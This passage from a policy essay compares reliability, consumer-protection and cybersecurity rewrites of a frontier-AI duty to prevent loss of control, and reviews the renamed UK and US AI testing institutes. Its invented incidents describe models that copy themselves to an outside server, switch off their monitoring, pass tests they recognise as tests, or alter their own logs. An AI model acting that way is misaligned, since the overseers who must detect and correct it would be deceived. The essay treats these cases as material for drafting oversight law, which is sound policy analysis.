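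This version still applies before harm occurs and still lets the regulator refuse. But the developer now writes the specification, and the laboratory checks performance instead of capability. A model that could disable its monitoring but never does so in the laboratory would pass, and clean test results are weak evidence about a model that can recognise a test. It is also unclear whether "into service" covers use inside the company.

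A consumer protection rule might read:

> It is a deceptive practice to offer a frontier model to the public without publishing the results of independent safety tests, or to misstate those results. The commission may order a company that breaks this rule to withdraw the model.

As with the Senate's disclosure bill, a company that accurately reports a danger may still release the model. The commission can act only if the company fails to report a danger or reports it dishonestly, and only once the model is available.

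The cybersecurity version might be:

> Every year, a developer must hire independent testers to look for ways into the systems that hold its frontier models. The developer must fix what they find and report unauthorised access within 72 hours. The agency may order a developer to disconnect a compromised system.

This version covers models that never leave the company, since it protects the systems that hold them. However, its testers look for outsiders breaking in, while the original rule was about the model itself escaping.

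| Question | Original | Reliability | Consumer protection | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | All frontier developers | Same | Only those selling to the public | Same |
| Trigger | Release, or 30 days of internal use | Entry into service | Offer to the public | Each year, or a break-in |
| Before or after harm? | Before | Before | Tests before, orders after | Tests before, orders after |
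| Who sets the standard? | Regulator | Developer | Nobody | Mostly the testers |
| Who verifies? | Evaluator chosen by the regulator | Accredited laboratory | Testers the developer hires | Testers the developer hires |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | Yes, if the model misses its specification | Withdrawal only | Disconnection only |
| Internal models | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Penalties | 3% of revenue | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

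None of the rewrites mentions a penalty, which is easy to omit when the drafter expects the borrowed law to supply one. If the reliability rule took the grid law's maximum of about $1.6 million per violation per day, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could break it for more than a year before the fines reached the original's cap of 3% of revenue, or $600 million. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the accumulated fines would exceed that 3% cap within ten days.

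#### Running incidents through the texts

Three invented incidents show the differences faster than the table does.

In the first case, a model copies itself to an outside server during testing and nobody is hurt. Under the original requirement, the evaluator reports this and the regulator can refuse release. The reliability rule has the same effect, provided the specification forbids the copying. The consumer rule requires only an accurate account of it. Under the cybersecurity rule, the developer may have nothing to report, because no outsider broke in.

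In the second case, a model behaves well throughout ordinary testing, but evaluators who test it harder find that it can switch off its monitoring. Only the original wording clearly lets a regulator act on that finding.

In the third case, a company uses a model internally for six months and the model alters its own activity logs. The original requirement would have required a test after the first month. The cybersecurity testers might notice the altered logs, but if the model had permission to write to them, no unauthorised access took place.

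#### Repairing the rewrites

Each version can be repaired. In the reliability version, the regulator would write a minimum specification requiring that the model be unable to evade control even when evaluators try to make it do so, and would define "service" to include internal use. The consumer version would ban the release of a model that fails its tests, and would cover bystanders and internal use, which any bill based on product law needs to add. The cybersecurity version would require testers to look for ways out of the system as well as ways in, and would count the developer's own model as a possible intruder. Security engineers already plan for insiders who abuse legitimate access, and they can treat a model the same way.

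After these repairs, every version again contains the idea of a model evading its developer's control. It is simpler to copy the original duty word for word into the borrowed law and change only the title, the findings and the choice of regulator.

### Two renamed institutes

Two governments have reworded the mandates of the public bodies that test frontier models, and enough time has passed to see whether those bodies' work has changed.

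#### Britain

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks. It also introduced a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

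Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Both remarks are hard to reconcile with the institute's original goal, which included social harms. AI Now, a research institute that studies the AI industry, interpreted the renaming as a shift towards defence and national security.

The press release did not mention loss of control. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the government had to consider risks that come "from the models themselves", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). A ministerial statement is not binding, but this one kept the subject on the record.

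The institute's later work went well beyond criminals and spies. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether models can copy themselves without help, and that summer it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on aligning and controlling AI. It has since published a large study of how chatbots persuade people and an estimate that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyberattack skills.

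On 29 November 2026 the institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Although the institute has "security" in its name, it plainly warned the government about loss of control, and Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day.

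The institute tests the most powerful models before release, and in October the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

#### The United States

The American institute opened in the Commerce Department under a 2023 executive order from President Biden, which listed evasion of human control among the dangers of powerful models. In 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with the British institute to test a model from each company before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

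On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate did not mention loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" makes it hard to add, since regulators want to prevent a loss of control before anyone can demonstrate one. The centre was also to be industry's main contact in government and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

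Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece republished by the Harvard Kennedy School, called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed.

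For most of a year MacKenzie's reading held up. The centre kept evaluating models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test theirs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts how the White House then intervened. In April 2026 it removed the new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the three testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

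ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the halt has at least partly ended. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a newer guide to handling incidents during training and testing.

Some of the content has gone too. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, reports Representative Ro Khanna's complaint in August that the centre's latest work left out propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The centre's 2025 mandate specifically included assessing foreign influence through AI, so putting a task in the mandate did not guarantee that it would be done either.

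Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

The centre has also changed its name again. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump signed an order on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its name now includes a term that campaigners use when they warn of extinction, and it still has no permanent leader.

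#### What the checklist finds, and what it misses

For both bodies, most of the eight answers are the same before and after 2025. Neither institute had legal powers before it was renamed. Developers still take part voluntarily, the institutes can test a model before release but cannot block its release, and there are no penalties.

Britain dropped bias and free speech from the harms it covers but kept loss of control, while the American mandate left out loss of control. Verifiers in the United States have also become less independent.

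The eight questions do not cover the other changes, which were in budgets, leadership and publication. Anyone judging a renamed body should also ask who pays for it, who can dismiss its head and whether it may publish without permission. Both institutes' names lost the word "safety" within four months of each other, but the institutes have fared very differently. A change of administration in Washington probably explains both the American renaming and much of what followed.

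One drawback of security language is that it gives officials a reason to keep things secret. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators asked the administration to explain the public process and standards by which it limits access to advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the voluntary testing framework finalised in August was still unpublished. Republicans have objected as well. In the Office of Senator Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina argued that publishing evaluations helps America compete. A drafter who chooses a cybersecurity or national-security frame should write a duty to publish into the rule.

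### Does reframing hide the real motive?

People who fear extinction but talk about outages may lose others' trust when somebody notices. AI safety advocates already have this problem. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as saying that outsiders find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations". He was criticising the field's reliance on fundraising and private deals, but a bill that hid its motive would add to the same suspicion.

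Opponents will also claim that a justification is a disguise when it may not be one. When Lutnick renamed the American institute, he said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The old institute's familiar justification did not protect it from that accusation.

The objection is weaker against someone who believes the reason they give. Kasirzadeh thinks AI safety is safety engineering, so she conceals nothing when she describes it that way. Choosing which true reason to mention first is also ordinary politics, and it differs from denying the others. A sponsor can test the framing by imagining a hearing at which an opponent asks, "Is this bill really about extinction?" If a truthful answer would defeat the bill, the framing is misleading. If the sponsor can answer, "Partly, and here are the other reasons," the question does little damage, particularly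 when the bill's explanatory notes already say the same.

### Does a narrow law become a ceiling?

Anton Leicht, whom Transformer also interviewed, worries that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk. A law can have the same effect, because legislators may feel they have dealt with AI, a federal law may block stronger state ones, and a regulator has to work within the law's definitions.

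American courts make the last problem worse. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political significance. A regulator that used a general reliability power to keep a major AI model off the market would face that argument in court.

Others answer that existential risk will not get into law on its own. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that organised groups will shape whatever Congress passes, and that AI safety will be "left out" if its advocates stay away from politics. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, favours taking "side roads to get to the destination".

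#### The Online Safety Act

Advocates of starting small often cite Britain's Online Safety Act. They say the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material online, led to a child safety law that has kept expanding into a general system for regulating online harm.

The Act's history supports only part of this. Russell died in 2017, and her father's public campaign in early 2019 made the issue much more pressing. But ministers had already promised legislation in May 2018, and their April 2019 white paper covered terrorism, child sexual abuse and disinformation as well as material harmful to children. The proposal was broad from the start and became narrower in November 2022, a year before the Act became law, when ministers removed the duties about content that is legal but harmful to adults.

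The Act has grown since. Ministers can add to its list of priority offences by regulation, and they have added cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm. Ofcom, the regulator, can revise its codes of practice without a new act. In 2026 the government added a 48-hour deadline for taking down intimate images and a power to restrict children's access to whole categories of service. The law has also survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures and a court challenge from the organisation behind Wikipedia. Public concern for children is a plausible reason it has lasted.

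The Act's expansion has only partly reached AI. Its main duties apply to search engines and to services where one user can encounter content from another, so a chatbot that talked to one person at a time without searching the web fell outside them. Closing that gap took new legislation, which followed the scandal over nude images of real people generated by Grok. Even after its extensions, the Act deals with what people see and do online, and it does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities or protect its weights.

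A narrow law can grow, mostly in the directions its drafters left open. For a frontier bill, that means expressly letting the regulator add harms, lower thresholds and issue new tests, and including loss of control in the initial list of harms even if the early duties about it are light. It also means stating that the federal rule is a minimum that states can add to.

### Do reliability rules turn into paperwork?

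In 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A contractor had prepared a safety case, a long written argument that the aircraft was safe to fly, and an outside adviser had looked at it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors and concluded that it had missed the key dangers, largely because everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A frontier developer's safety framework could go wrong in the same way.

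AI developers already have too much control over the evidence for their safety claims. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), those claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. The paper proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

Reliability language does not itself cause a requirement to lose substance. SB 53 names catastrophic risk but mostly requires documents, while aviation certification is written in engineering language and can be used to ground an aircraft. Kasirzadeh expects measurable standards to leave firms less room for compliance theatre. That holds if someone other than the firm does the measuring.

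A regulator can check a developer's test results without rerunning every test. Suppose a developer submits 200 results and the regulator reruns ten, chosen at random. If a fifth of the results are wrong, the regulator has about a 90% chance of finding at least one bad result. If only one in 20 is wrong, the chance falls to about 40%, so the regulator should always rerun important tests and sample the rest at random. This works only if the regulator has access to the model. Burnham's proposed principles for international rules on AI would go further and might have independent experts working inside the laboratories, according to the transcript of his evidence in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

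### Several true reasons for one rule

A sponsor does not always have to choose one frame, because many requirements have more than one honest justification. A rule that keeps models contained during testing protects other companies from being hacked, protects customers' data and reduces the risk of a model escaping for good. Burnham combined frames when he told the committee that Britain had recorded more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and in the same answer read out the institute's warning about control.

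Some requirements depend more than others on the catastrophic justification. For each one, a drafter can cross out that justification and ask whether the remaining reasons would still justify the rule at full strength. Incident reports, shutdown drills and weight security mostly pass. Tests of whether a model can help with pathogens fail, as does a power to refuse the release of a model that works exactly as advertised. Those clauses need the catastrophic reason stated in the bill's findings, where a court or a later legislature can read it.
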